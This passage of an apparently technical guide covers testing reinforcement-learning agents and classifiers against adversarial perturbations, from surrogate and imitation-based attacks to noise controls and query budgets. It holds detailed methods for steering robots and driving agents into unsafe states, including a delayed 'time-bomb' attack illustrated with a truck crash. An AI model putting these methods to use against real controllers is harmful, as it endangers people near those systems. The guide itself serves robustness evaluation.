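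An attacker who reads all three signals can also choose when to attack. For every available action, one network predicts the next frame and another estimates the reward that would follow. The attacker perturbs the current frame only if the reward estimates differ widely between actions, because a wrong action then loses the most reward. This timing method did better than attacking at random times but worse than using a surrogate agent to time the attack, which had learned the consequences of actions by trying them.

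Inkawhich and colleagues trained their target agents to tolerate random noise, because small random perturbations alone had significantly lowered the return of ordinary agents. The drops in return under attack are therefore better evidence that the directions of the perturbations mattered. An iterative attack with momentum did no better than one-step FGSM, perhaps because it overfitted to the tester's network.

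Training requires a lot of data. The team filled a buffer with 100,000 observations, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, refilled it, and continued this way for 2.5 million iterations in total. If one iteration is one batch, that takes about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million observations. At 15 decisions a second, the target would have to play for about four days.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

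Zhao and colleagues also learned to predict the target's actions, but from a fixed set of 500 recorded episodes. They used a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network that turns one series into another and that researchers had developed largely for translation. It computes

$$(\hat a_t,\hat a_{t+1},\dots,\hat a_{t+m-1})=f(A_{t-1},S_{t-1},s_t)$$

from three inputs: the agent's recent actions $A_{t-1}$, its recent observations $S_{t-1}$, and the current observation $s_t$. The output is a prediction of the next $m$ actions, where $m$ was either 1 or 10. Each input has its own branch of the network. The two histories pass through recurrent layers, which read a series one item at a time, and the game images also pass through convolutional layers. The network adds the results together and predicts the actions from the sum.

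The test has four steps:

1. Record the agent with random exploration switched off. Keep 90% of the data for training and 10% for checking.
2. Choose the length of the histories. The team trained a model briefly for each length up to 50 and picked the most accurate. Each trial took 1% of the full training time, so the search added about half as much again.
3. Train the model fully with that length.
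4. During the game, wait until the histories are full. Then run FGSM or PGD on the model at every step, changing only $s_t$, and add the perturbation to the target's newest frame.

For agents trained with DQN, the models reached these accuracies on the data set aside for checking:

| Game | Next action: accuracy | Next action: history length | Next ten actions: accuracy | Next ten actions: history length |
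|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 50 | 83% | 50 |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 10 | 82% | 5 |
| Pong | 97% | 2 | 97% | 10 |

Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, has only four numbers as input and two possible actions, so random guessing would predict the agent's action correctly 50% of the time. The model for Pong needed only two past steps to predict the next action, which suggests that the agent relied on little history.

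Some agents were hard to disrupt despite high accuracy. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, but the Space Invaders agent required a norm of at least 4.0. On an 84 × 84 frame, these norms correspond to typical changes of about 0.01 and 0.05 per pixel. Random noise of the same size lowered the return about as much.

#### Changing an action several steps ahead

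Because the model predicts ten actions, the tester can try to change a later one. The attack computes how the prediction for $a_{t+m}$ depends on the current frame, perturbs that frame, and leaves later frames unchanged. Zhao and colleagues call this a time-bomb attack. In their example, an attacker makes a self-driving truck crash after a delay long enough for the attacker to get out of the way.

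The model was trained on a DQN agent, and the perturbations were then tested on agents trained with A2C or Rainbow. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the attack worked better on A2C than on Rainbow, and better in Space Invaders than in Pong. With limits above 0.7, it changed the chosen action more than 70% of the time for every game and agent.

These perturbations are very large, and a limit of 0.7 can destroy most of the picture. A changed action is also weak evidence of control over the agent. If the perturbation alters the first action, the game takes a different course, and later actions may differ simply because the agent sees different frames. To show control, a tester would have to choose a particular later action and check whether the agent takes it more often than it does after random noise.

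The delays are also short. At 15 decisions a second, ten actions take two-thirds of a second, whereas a five-second delay would require predicting 75 actions ahead.

#### Why the copy gets worse during an attack

Zhao and his co-authors noticed that their attacks became less effective as each attack went on. They suspect that the attack led the agent into states missing from the model's training data. A skilled Pong agent rarely lets the ball get far from its paddle at the critical moment, so recordings of its play contain few examples of how it responds when this happens. The first successful perturbation may put the agent in that position.

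Suppose that the copy predicts 97% of actions correctly in familiar states and 50% in unfamiliar ones. If each perturbed step has a 5% chance of moving the agent into unfamiliar states, and it never returns, then after 20 steps the agent has only a 36% chance of still being in a familiar state, and the copy's expected accuracy has fallen to 67%. A stronger attack drives the agent away from the recorded states sooner, so the copy guiding the attack loses accuracy faster.

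The usual accuracy check won't reveal this problem, because the held-out data come from the same undisturbed play. Targeted attacks also work less well when the recordings never show the agent taking the target action in a given situation, because the model then has little basis for predicting which perturbation would cause that action.

The owner could help by supplying recordings of episodes that start from unusual positions, or in which random noise or forced mistakes push the agent off course. The tester could then see how the agent recovers. A surrogate agent trained in the environment has less need of such recordings, because it made many mistakes of its own while learning.

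#### Attacking safety with recordings of safe behaviour

Some agents must earn reward while staying within a safety limit, such as a maximum speed. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can make such an agent behave unsafely using only recordings of it behaving safely. The attacker doesn't know the safety limit and has to infer it from the states the agent avoids.

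The method uses 20 recorded episodes and three networks:

1. A dynamics model $f$ learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. The tester trains a new agent in an environment that matches the target's task. This agent becomes the surrogate policy $\pi$.
3. A constraint model $c$ learns to give a score of −1 to observations from the recordings and +1 to observations from the new agent's runs. The new agent then trains to earn reward while avoiding high scores, and the tester updates the constraint model with its latest runs.

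States with high scores are ones that the new agent visits but the safe agent does not. Some of these will be unsafe, and others will just be unusual. During the test, the attack uses 25 steps of PGD to find

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}c\big(f(o_t,\pi(o_t+\delta))\big)$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation. The surrogate policy receives the perturbed observation and chooses an action. The dynamics model predicts where that action leads, and the constraint model scores the result. The dynamics model receives the clean observation because a perturbation changes what the agent sees but not where it is.

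The method doesn't query the target beyond its normal operation. However, it needs the matching environment and the task's reward, so recordings alone are not enough.

Fan and colleagues tested it on five simulated driving and flying tasks. On the four car and drone tasks, each of up to 300 steps in an episode adds at most 1 to the safety cost, so the cost roughly counts unsafe steps. On MetaDrive, a driving simulator, it counts steps above the speed limit. The table gives the average cost per episode at the largest perturbation limit for each task:

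| Task | Perturbation limit | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The limits apply to raw sensor values, so they aren't comparable between tasks. The attack caused a higher cost than every random baseline in 12 of the 15 conditions (five tasks with three limits each). The exceptions were CarRun at the smallest limit and DroneRun at the two smaller ones. In seven conditions, the attack also beat two attacks that used the target's own estimates of future reward and cost.

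Measuring only return would have missed much of the damage. On MetaDrive, the average return fell only from 256.5 without an attack to 246.7 at the largest limit. On DroneRun, return rose from 829 to 964 between the smallest and largest limits, while the cost rose from 9 to 256. Total cost can also mislead. As the limit on DroneCircle increased from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, but the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, which lowered the total. A safety test should therefore report cost per step and early endings alongside return.

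Much of the effect came from the constraint model. In a separate test that used the target's gradients, the team trained this model on shuffled labels so that it could not learn which states the safe agent avoided. The cost fell from 100.7 to 52.8 on CarCircle and from 267.1 to 83.9 on DroneRun.

The recordings can come from an agent other than the target. The team paired independently trained agents on the same task and attacked one with recordings of the other. The attack beat random noise in 25 of 33 conditions, compared with 19 of 33 when it used the target's own recordings. The result of 12 out of 15 may therefore be somewhat better than a tester should expect on a new agent. On CarRun, the attacker's training sometimes failed with one agent's recordings but worked with another's, so a tester should try several sets if the owner has them.

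##### The robot trial

The team also attacked a small wheeled robot that used a camera to drive around an indoor track. A network compressed each picture into 128 numbers, and the attack perturbed these numbers and the robot's measured speed and rate of turn. This represents an attacker inside the robot's software. The team did not try to fool the camera itself.

With a limit of 0.1, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments of up to 300 steps. It never left the track in 5 segments with random noise or in 20 without an attack. Five segments are too few to rule out a high failure rate under noise, since a robot with a 45% chance of leaving the track in each segment would still complete all five about one time in 20. But even 45% is far below 17 of 19. Two simpler attacks that used the same surrogate but only tried to change the robot's action made it leave the track in 10 of 25 segments,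 which suggests that aiming for unsafe states helps. The team ran the trials in separate blocks over two days, so changes in the robot or the room could account for some of the differences.

##### Defences and their price

Fan and colleagues then attacked six kinds of hardened agents on three tasks. Three kinds had trained on perturbed observations. The other three had trained with regularisation, which penalises a policy if a small change in its observation changes its action much. The table gives the safety cost with a limit of 0.10:

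| Target | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained on perturbed observations | 65.1–71.9 | 29.1–46.7 | 108.2–259.2 |
| Regularised | 0.8–56.1 | 9.9–15.3 | 0.0–28.6 |

Regularisation lowered the safety cost on every task, but the agents performed worse. On DroneRun, it reduced the return without an attack from 1,137 to 553, and the team excluded one regularised agent because its return was close to zero. The lowest cost on CarCircle, 0.8, rose to 7.5 when the attack used the target's own gradients. Some of the apparent protection therefore arose because the attack transferred poorly to the target, but most of it was real.

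Tests with random noise made training on perturbed observations look more effective than it was. On CarCircle, this training cut the cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the learned attack still caused a cost of at least 65. On DroneRun, agents trained this way were less safe under attack than the undefended one. The team tested only one agent for each defence and task, so the exact ranking of the defences could change with another training run.

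An owner might also add noise or random behaviour to the recordings before releasing them. This reduced the attack's effect in 14 of 15 conditions on DroneCircle but made it up to 25 times as damaging on DroneRun. Slower driving helped more. CarRun agents trained by another algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less return, but they had no unsafe steps at limits up to 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the original agent.

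### Spending the queries beforehand

A tester who can query a copy of the agent in a simulator can train a network to produce perturbations for it. SEBA, the black-box attack by Huang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2017 study), does this for agents that act on camera images. It trains four networks:

- The generator $G$ takes a frame and returns a perturbation. During the test, it is the only one the tester needs.
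- The shadow critic $Q$ estimates how much reward the target will collect after it receives a perturbed frame and takes an action. It gives the generator a gradient to follow, which the target can't supply.
- The discriminator $D$ learns to tell clean frames from perturbed ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are harder to notice.
- The world model predicts the next frame and reward, so that some of the training can take place without the simulator.

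The tester first records some play and trains the world model on it. Training then alternates between two stages. In the first, the generator stays fixed while the target plays on perturbed frames, and the critic learns from the rewards. For each step, the critic's estimate moves towards

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,Q(s'_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the next perturbed frame, $a_{t+1}$ is the target's action on it, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the second stage, the critic stays fixed and the generator learns to lower

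$$-\log D(s')+\lambda\,Q(s',a)$$

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the perturbed frame $s'$ as clean, and the second is small when the critic predicts little reward. The weight $\lambda$, which the team set to 1, balances the two terms. Each stage lasts 5,000 steps, and the team repeated the pair of stages 20 times.

On the five simulated-body tasks described earlier, with the same L-infinity limit of 8/255, SEBA cut the return further than SimBA did. It lowered the return from 859 to 1.6 on Cheetah Run and from 944 to 36 on Walker Walk. In separate targeted tests, SEBA moved one component of the action into a chosen interval 91% to 99% of the time, while PGD, which had access to the agent's weights, did so 37% to 77% of the time.

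#### What the training costs

Training SEBA took 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the target, after which the attack needed no queries. SimBA, at 400 queries per decision, would use 800,000 queries in two episodes of 1,000 decisions each, and 4 million in ten. At 1 millisecond per query, SEBA's queries take about 13 minutes, plus the time to train the four networks.

The world model reduces steps in the environment but not queries to the target. It adds four imagined steps for each real one, and the target has to choose an action in all five, so 160,000 real steps require 800,000 queries. Without the world model, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 steps in the environment. A tester with a fast simulator could leave the world model out.

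OPTIMAL, an earlier black-box attack, needed 4 million steps and 4 million queries, and the attacked agent still had a return of 272 on Cheetah Run. OPTIMAL treats the attacker as a reinforcement learning agent whose action is the whole perturbation. For an 84 × 84 colour image, that action has 21,168 numbers, too many to explore well by trial and error. SEBA's generator instead uses the critic's gradient to tell which direction to change each number.

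#### Training on the states that the attack creates

SEBA avoids much of the problem with undisturbed recordings because its critic learns while the target is under attack. To measure how much this matters, the team trained another version whose critic saw only clean frames:

| Task | Return without attack | Critic trained on perturbed frames | Critic trained on clean frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 1.6 | 19.3 |
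| Walker Walk | 944 | 35.7 | 118.1 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 17.1 | 60.3 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 0.3 | 13.0 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 10.8 |

Using clean data weakened the attack on every task, which supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation for their own declining results. The attack still removed at least 87% of the return.

SEBA was less effective on Atari games. It lowered the return of Rainbow agents from 34 to 10 in Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien. In Pong, it lowered the return only from 21 to 3, so the agent still won on average. PA-AD, an attack that uses the agent's gradients, lowered the Pong return to −21, the lowest possible.

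#### One perturbation for every frame

The cheapest attack to run adds the same stored perturbation throughout the game. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* computes such universal perturbations from one recorded episode. Its attacks are white-box, because they copy the target's weights. The main method, UAP-S, works as follows:

1. Keep the recorded states in which the agent's ratings of its actions differ more than average.
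2. Start with a perturbation of zero and add it to each of these states in turn.
3. If the agent's action doesn't change, use DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would change it. Include this in the perturbation, and keep every value within the size limit.
4. Repeat until the perturbation changes the action in 95% of the states, or until a maximum number of rounds.

UAP-S computes a separate pattern for each of the four frames in a stack, while a variant, UAP-O, uses one pattern for all four. Another version averages the gradients from a recording, much as Xiao and colleagues did with the first frames of a live game.

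The paper measured how long each attack took against a DQN agent in Pong. To work in real time, an attack had to finish within 16.3 milliseconds, the gap between two frames minus the agent's response time.

| Attack | Time before the game | Time during the game |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, new for each state | None | 1.3 ms |
| Averaged gradients, from the live game | None | 5.3 s |
| Averaged gradients, from a recording | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms |
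| UAP-S | 36.4 s | 0.027 ms |
| UAP-O | 138.3 s | 0.027 ms |

FGSM is fast enough, but the version in this comparison waits for the whole stack of frames and then changes some that the agent has already stored. The precomputed attacks can change each frame as it arrives. With an L-infinity limit of 0.01, all five attacks destroyed the agents' performance in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, except for a PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise caused no significant drop. On two simulated walking tasks, the attacks needed a limit of about 0.2 to work well.

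These times don't include obtaining a copy of the target. The paper leaves a black-box version to future work and proposes extracting a copy first. A tester could instead compute the perturbation on a surrogate agent or an imitator, but the reported drops don't measure how well it would transfer. The paper dismisses earlier methods that use such copies as too slow because they query the agent repeatedly, although the networks of Inkawhich and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues learn by observation and send no queries during the attack.

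A regularised Pong agent kept its perfect score of 21 against all five attacks at a perturbation limit of 0.01. At 0.02, the three precomputed attacks cut its score to between −20.6 and −21. The agent had trained against a limit of only 1/255, or about 0.004. A tester should therefore try several limits, including some well above the one used in training.

Perturbing every frame is also easy to detect from the agent's behaviour. The paper's detector, AD³, learns how often each action follows another in normal play and raises an alarm when the pattern changes too much. It caught every attack in Pong without a false alarm but did less well in Breakout, where attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions. If the target has such a monitor, the tester should record when the alarm sounds and how much return the agent has lost by then.

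## Judging whether the test has shown anything

An attack can fail because the target is robust or because the attack is weak. If an agent's return falls, the tester may have chosen the perturbation well, or any disturbance of that size would have lowered the return. The tester has to run controls to find out which explanation is right.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they give an attack no useful direction, although small harmful perturbations still exist. Some defences do this deliberately, by adding a step that has no derivative. Others do it as a side effect of training, and defensive distillation is the best-known case. It changes the softmax, the function that turns a network's logits $z_i$ into probabilities, by adding a temperature $T$:

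$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defence has three steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Train a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, at the same temperature.
3. Use the second network at $T=1$.

During training, the division by $T$ shrinks the logits, so the second network learns to make them about $T$ times as large. At $T=1$ the logits are no longer shrunk, so the probabilities become almost exactly 0 and 1. Suppose there are two labels and the network, trained at $T=100$, learns to give the correct label a probability of 90%. Its logits then differ by $100\ln 9$, or about 220. At $T=1$, the wrong label's probability is less than $10^{-95}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0.

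The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is $p_i-1$ for the correct label and $p_i$ for any other. Both are now 0, so the gradient is 0 at every pixel, and FGSM returns the original image for any $\epsilon$.

A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a network is robust. Brendel and colleagues recount that distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attacks on the logits, which don't saturate, and the success rate returned to almost 100%.

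Brendel and colleagues checked the defence in another way, with the Boundary Attack, which received only the top label. The table gives the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of values in the image:

| Attack | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | $4.2\times10^{-2}$ | fails | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | fails |
| Boundary Attack | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ | $4.2\times10^{-3}$ | $5.6\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |

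These distances are squared, so they exaggerate the increases in L2 norm, which were about 8% and 50%. On CIFAR-10, the random walk may simply have searched less well on the distilled network.

FGSM is also misleading when nothing masks the gradients. On the standard MNIST network, its perturbations were 3.4 times as long as the Boundary Attack's, so a tester who ran only FGSM would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness. The ranking of stronger white-box attacks varies between networks. The Carlini and Wagner attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool on MNIST, but larger ones on CIFAR-10 and all three ImageNet networks. A tester should run several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each input.

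An attack that needs only the model's predicted labels is the most direct check for gradient masking. A score-based attack is less reliable because some training methods make the scores nearly constant around each input, so finite differences also give a gradient close to zero.

Raising the perturbation limit is another useful control. If every pixel may change by 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give all of these the same label, so with ten equally common labels it is wrong on at least 90% of them. An attack that succeeds on fewer than 90% of images at this limit isn't working properly.

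A surrogate attack that beats a white-box attack on the same target is also a warning sign, as happened with the digit classifier trained on small FGSM perturbations. The white-box attacker could have used the surrogate too, so the target's own gradients must have been misleading.

### When a surrogate attack fails

A surrogate attack depends on the target's robustness and on how closely the surrogate's gradients match the target's. If it fails, either could be the reason. An owner who supplies the weights lets the tester run a white-box attack on the target for comparison, with the same inputs and perturbation limit:

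| White-box attack | Surrogate attack | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The target is fragile and the surrogate is good enough. |
| Succeeds | Fails | The target is fragile and the surrogate is poor. |
| Fails | Succeeds | The target masks its gradients, or the white-box attack has a fault. |
| Fails | Fails | The target may be robust, or both attacks may be weak. A label-only attack is the next step. |

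The wheeled-robot trial by Fan and colleagues shows how much the surrogate can matter. One attack tried to change the robot's action as much as possible. It made the robot leave the track in all 5 segments when it used the controller's own gradients, but in only 4 of 10 when it used a surrogate's. A tester with only the second result would have thought the robot much safer than it was.

However, white-box access doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Another attack in that trial used the controller's estimate of future safety cost, but it made the robot leave the track in only 3 of 10 segments. The estimate hardly changed within the perturbation limit, and following its gradient mainly slowed the robot. The team's main attack used a surrogate and succeeded in 17 of 19 segments. The white-box reference should therefore include attacks with different aims.

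Attacks that query the target can leave the same doubt. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. A few of the perturbations they found were as small as those on ImageNet networks, but most had an L2 norm roughly 100 to 300 times as large. They concluded that the Clarifai models were harder to attack. Without the weights, though, nobody could check whether the decision boundary was that far away or the search had missed a closer part of it.

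### Success against queries and perturbation size

A success rate depends on how many queries the attack may use and how large a perturbation it may make. Let $D_i(q)$ be the norm of the smallest successful perturbation found for image $i$ in the first $q$ queries. For $N$ images, the success rate is

$$S(q,\epsilon)=\frac{\text{number of images with } D_i(q)\le\epsilon}{N}$$

Suppose the smallest perturbations found for four images have norms of 3, 6, 9 and 20 after 1,000 queries, and 1, 2, 4 and 12 after 10,000. With a limit of 5, the extra queries raise the success rate from 25% to 75%. With a limit of 10, the rate is 75% at both query counts, so the extra queries seem useless.

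A tester should therefore plot success against queries, with a separate curve for each of several perturbation limits. For an attack that keeps shrinking its perturbation, such as HopSkipJump, one log is enough to plot all the curves. An attack that works within a fixed limit, such as Square Attack, has to be rerun for each limit. If a curve is still rising when the queries run out, the attack would probably have succeeded more often with a larger query budget.

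Published success rates often leave out either the query budget or the limit on perturbation size. Mahmood and colleagues checked whether the rates published for 20 attacks included only attempts that produced a wrong label, stayed within a query budget, and kept the perturbation within a size limit. Only the rates for QEBA and SurFree met all three conditions.

One survey lists reported success rates against Inception-v3 of 100% for ZO-ADMM and 92.2% for Square Attack, but only Square Attack had a limit on the size of its change to the image, an L2 norm of 5. Without a limit, an attack can succeed by replacing the image altogether.

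Comparing attacks tested under different limits can mislead in the same way. An attack called P-RGF was tested with a limit of 16.4, more than three times the limit for Square Attack. On the same network, P-RGF had a higher reported success rate, at 98.1%, and needed fewer queries on average, 745 compared with 1,100.

### Changed actions and lost return

For an agent, the tester also has to check whether the direction of the perturbation mattered. Zhao and colleagues did this by comparing FGSM and PGD with Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm. FGSM and PGD used gradients from their model of the agent, while the noise used no information about the agent. They attacked agents in Cartpole, Space Invaders and Pong, with 20 runs for each result.

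When Zhao and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD with noise on Cartpole, both attacks changed the agent's action more often than noise did, whether the agent had trained with DQN, A2C or Rainbow. In all three games, however, the attacks lowered the return only about as much as noise. Zhao and colleagues call the lack of a noise baseline a serious flaw in earlier research on attacking agents.

Both findings can be true because many wrong actions do no harm. In Atari Pong, the agent usually has six actions, but the paddle can only move up, move down or stay still, so some changes of action have no effect. Others happen while the ball is far away, and the agent has time to correct them.

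Suppose a game has 1,000 decisions, but only 50 matter, and the agent loses one point for each wrong action among those 50. An attack changes 400 actions and noise changes 200. If each changes only five of the decisions that matter, the agent loses five points in both cases. Such a small number is plausible because agents often strongly prefer one action at critical moments, which makes that action harder to change.

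Even at critical moments, additional wrong actions may make no difference. Suppose the agent misses the ball if any of its last ten actions is wrong. Noise that changes each action with 30% probability makes it miss 97% of the time. An attack that changes 60% of actions can raise this only to 99.99%.

Cartpole is also unusually easy to disrupt with random noise. It has only four inputs, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.5 with the gradient, compared with 1/84 for an 84 × 84 frame.

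Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't show that noise generally works as well as a computed perturbation. In the TORCS driving test, a random perturbation left the agent's return unchanged, while a computed one within the same limit removed almost all of it. Their comparison may partly reflect the quality of their model's gradients.

#### How many runs a comparison needs

Zhao and colleagues found that the effect of an attack varied widely between runs, because it depended on the agent's state when the attack began. An agent far from any hazard is harder to make fail.

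With 20 attack runs and 20 noise runs, the difference between the two average returns has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.32 standard deviations of a single run. Two standard errors are about 0.63 standard deviations, so an attack could be moderately better than noise without a clear difference in the results. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations at the same two-standard-error threshold, a tester needs about 200 runs of each kind.

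Pairing the runs reduces the number needed. The tester starts the attacked game and the noise game from the same state with the same random seed, then compares their returns. If paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, 40 pairs are as informative as 200 separate runs of each kind.

### Choosing the noise

The random noise used for comparison should match the attack in both L-infinity and L2 norm. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ has the same L-infinity limit as FGSM, but its L2 norm is only about 58% as large, so the comparison makes the attack look better than it is. Moving each pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random matches both norms, except at pixels that reach black or white.

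The kind of noise matters too. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) tried four kinds and, at each perturbation limit, used the one that lowered the return most as their baseline. Two were the usual uniform and Gaussian noise. The third pushed every value in the same direction by random amounts, and the fourth changed only gradually from one step to the next.

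They attacked teams of cooperating agents on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six in a simulated warehouse and six battles in the game StarCraft. Each result came from 50 episodes. The study compared the noise with two new attacks:

- The Align attack reads the agents' observations but not their actions. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then uses PGD to make the predictions as wrong as possible, so that the agents receive conflicting information. The team recorded 5,000 steps for training but found that 1,000 were enough.
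- The Hadamard attack reads nothing. It adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation, and the patterns for different agents are perpendicular. With two agents and four inputs, the patterns could be $(\epsilon,\epsilon,\epsilon,\epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,-\epsilon)$.

The Align attack worked consistently across the six StarCraft battles, but the Hadamard attack had trouble beating the strongest noise in three of them. In some warehouse and food-gathering tasks where agents could see only nearby squares, the Hadamard attack did as well as the Align attack or better. A fixed pattern like Hadamard's can therefore be a tougher baseline than noise, and it requires no queries.

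The study also used a random baseline for choosing which agents to attack, applying Hadamard patterns to a few agents picked either at random or with the Align network. The network's choices lowered the return further, by an average of 11.5% of the normal return in the food-gathering tasks, 6.2% in the warehouse and 6.3% in StarCraft. The largest extra drop was 57.7%, but in some tests the random choice lowered the return slightly more.

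Taking the strongest of four kinds of noise makes the baseline slightly too strong, because one kind may have produced the lowest return by chance. If all four were equally harmful, the lowest average return would be about one standard error below the true value. A tester can avoid this by choosing the noise on one set of seeds and measuring its effect on another.

Andam and colleagues used a white-box attack to help choose their perturbation limits, and saw no point in limits at which noise beat that attack. This check is sensible, but it favours limits at which a computed attack has an advantage. The tester should also report the limit at which noise does as well as the attack.

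### Attacking only at chosen moments

If only some decisions matter, an attacker can ignore the others. According to Zhao and colleagues, Lin and colleagues argued in 2017 that perturbing every frame was unrealistic, partly because it raises the risk of detection. Lin and colleagues' attack perturbed a quarter of the steps and did as much damage as perturbing all of them, which fits the explanation that most wrong actions do little harm. They still needed the target's weights to compute the perturbations.

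A timed attack needs two controls, because either the timing or the perturbation could explain its effect. One control applies the same kind of perturbation equally often but at random moments, and the other applies matched noise at the chosen moments. If the noise lowers the return as much as the attack does, the timing explains the effect.

### What return leaves out

An attack can make an agent unsafe without lowering its return, because return measures only what the designer chose to reward. A car rewarded for progress may earn as much or more when it speeds. In Fan and colleagues' driving test, speeding increased while the return hardly fell.

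An episode's total safety cost is the average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps, so it can fall when an attack ends episodes early, as it did in the DroneCircle task. If each unsafe step adds 1, an agent that is unsafe on 10% of 300 steps has a total of 30. Under a stronger attack, it may be unsafe on 30% of its steps but crash after 50, for a total of 15.

In the robot trial, Fan and colleagues counted every step that the robot missed after leaving the track as unsafe, which kept early exits from lowering the measured cost. A robot that left after 93 of 300 steps therefore had a cost of at least 69%, even if it had driven safely until then. But the combined figure doesn't show whether unsafe driving or early exits caused an increase.

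In other tasks, an attack makes episodes longer. Andam and colleagues point out that a weak attacker may only delay a team of agents, which still costs electricity and computing time. The table shows how much the Align attack lengthened episodes in four of the food-gathering tasks:

| Grid and view | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, whole grid | 6% | 52% | 193% | 286% |
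| 8 × 8, whole grid, all agents must act together | 11% | 104% | 227% | 227% |
| 8 × 8, one square in each direction | 1% | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| 10 × 10, one square in each direction | −6% | 2% | 17% | 23% |

These changes are relative to normal play, with no figures for noise, so they don't show how much of the delay came from the design of the attack.

### Checklist

- Run the target without an attack, under the same conditions and close in time. The robot in Fan and colleagues' trial broke a speed or turning limit on 9% of steps even when nobody attacked it.
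- Run noise that matches the attack in both norms, at the same moments. Try more than one kind.
- Run several white-box attacks if the owner can supply the weights, and a label-only attack if they fail.
- Use several random seeds and starting states, and pair the attacked runs with the noise runs. Test more than one trained agent if the claim is about a training method.
- State what the attacker could read, change and query, and which networks, recordings or environments the attacker had.
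- Count all queries, including those for training, tuning and failed attempts, and report success at several budgets and perturbation limits.
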